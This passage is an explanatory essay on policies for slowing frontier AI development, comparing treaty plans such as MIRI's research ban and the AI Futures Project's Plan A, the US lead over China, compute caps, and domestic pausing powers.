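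A common objection is that restrictions on data centres won't stop research on algorithms. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one reader argues that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wants governments to restrict what AI researchers can teach and publish, as the United States has done with military radar since the Second World War, which is almost the opposite of making all research public.

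In the replies, another reader thinks about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case limits on chips would slow most of it. A third asks what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both knew of a very efficient algorithm and kept it secret. Each could run it without the other finding out, so the treaty would hold only if both feared the AI itself enough not to run the algorithm. Someone who helped write the plan adds that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

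Publishing everything seems the better choice as long as dangerous AI needs a large data centre, because openness helps inspectors and using any new discovery still takes chips they can watch. If dangerous AI could run on a few hundred ordinary computers, publishing the method would be disastrous. Governments should therefore agree in advance, by treaty, on what evidence would make them switch from openness to secrecy.

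### MIRI's longer stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a stricter treaty, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. Westover describes the aim as an international ban that lasts until there is a science of building powerful AI safely.

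Under Plan A, AI does much of the safety research during the slowdown. MIRI's leaders would rather stop at an earlier checkpoint and leave alignment to people with enhanced intelligence. Which plan is better depends on whether alignment is too hard for people without enhanced intelligence, even with help from human-level AI.

In the discussion of Plan A, one reader says people could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. This reader would use the extra decades for human enhancement. A Plan A author replies that enhancement is only one of several ways to be better prepared. For example, the burden of proof could shift onto developers, or reliable lie detectors could become common. Enhanced people might also race to build superintelligence, and get there sooner because they were smarter.

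Speed is the more serious problem. The same author thinks raising the whole world's intelligence by three standard deviations is almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60. MIRI's route needs far fewer people, perhaps only a few thousand researchers. But if the method works on embryos, even the first of these researchers would need at least 20 years to grow up and train. The treaty would have to last through several changes of government in every major country before anyone knew whether the plan was working.

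### If China doesn't wait

The most common objection to any American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei partly agrees, and he still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

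The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months. It expects China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American algorithms and training on the outputs of American models, which would no longer be improving. American companies are also bad at keeping secrets from foreign governments, so racing ahead with weak security could give China the strongest models soon after they were built. A slower pace with better security might widen the lead.

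The United States also has further room to slow capabilities research because it has more computing power than China, by a factor of nine according to Forethought's estimate. If American companies used 15% of their computing power for capabilities research and Chinese companies used 64%, the Americans would still be using about twice as much. This is reassuring about a cap on such research, but less so about a complete halt. The comparison also treats each country as a single project, although several companies split the American advantage.

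A lead of this size allows about a year of waiting. Lifland criticises Amodei on this point. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and seldom mentions international coordination, while Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, the United States can't wait long enough by itself. He would have the United States pause at once to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China raced anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

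### Who would order the wait

Most of the domestic measures don't need a treaty between rivals. According to the AI Futures Project, the American government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation. There is some support inside the industry too. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to help develop the means to pace automated AI research internationally. Lotz reports that on the day of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. None of this commits anybody to stop, but a later agreement could use a hotline and a team of auditors.

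The power to stop a company can also be abused. A government could reject a safety case because it dislikes the company, and the bias would be hard to prove. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science is so immature, but still wants the government to have the power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. A cap on computing power is harder to abuse because it applies equally to every company, and an official who took a bribe to ignore a violation would be easier to catch.

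Development could also resume from a worse position than before. Companies might spend a pause preparing data for the next training run, and Plan A would leave the world with far more chips, so it relies on the threat to destroy them. A short domestic pause leaves less time for such a stockpile to build up, but it could still end badly if a company has improved its algorithms in private and starts training as soon as the government allows it.

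Waiting to begin is also risky. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start roughly when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that date range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start sooner. If a government planned to act at that point, a more dangerous system might arrive while people were still arguing over whether AI had reached it. The project therefore wants trials now, beginning with a requirement that companies spend 5% to 20% of their computing power on safety research that they publish. A trial of that size would cost fairly little and would show whether auditors can account for a company's chips before anything important depends on the answer.
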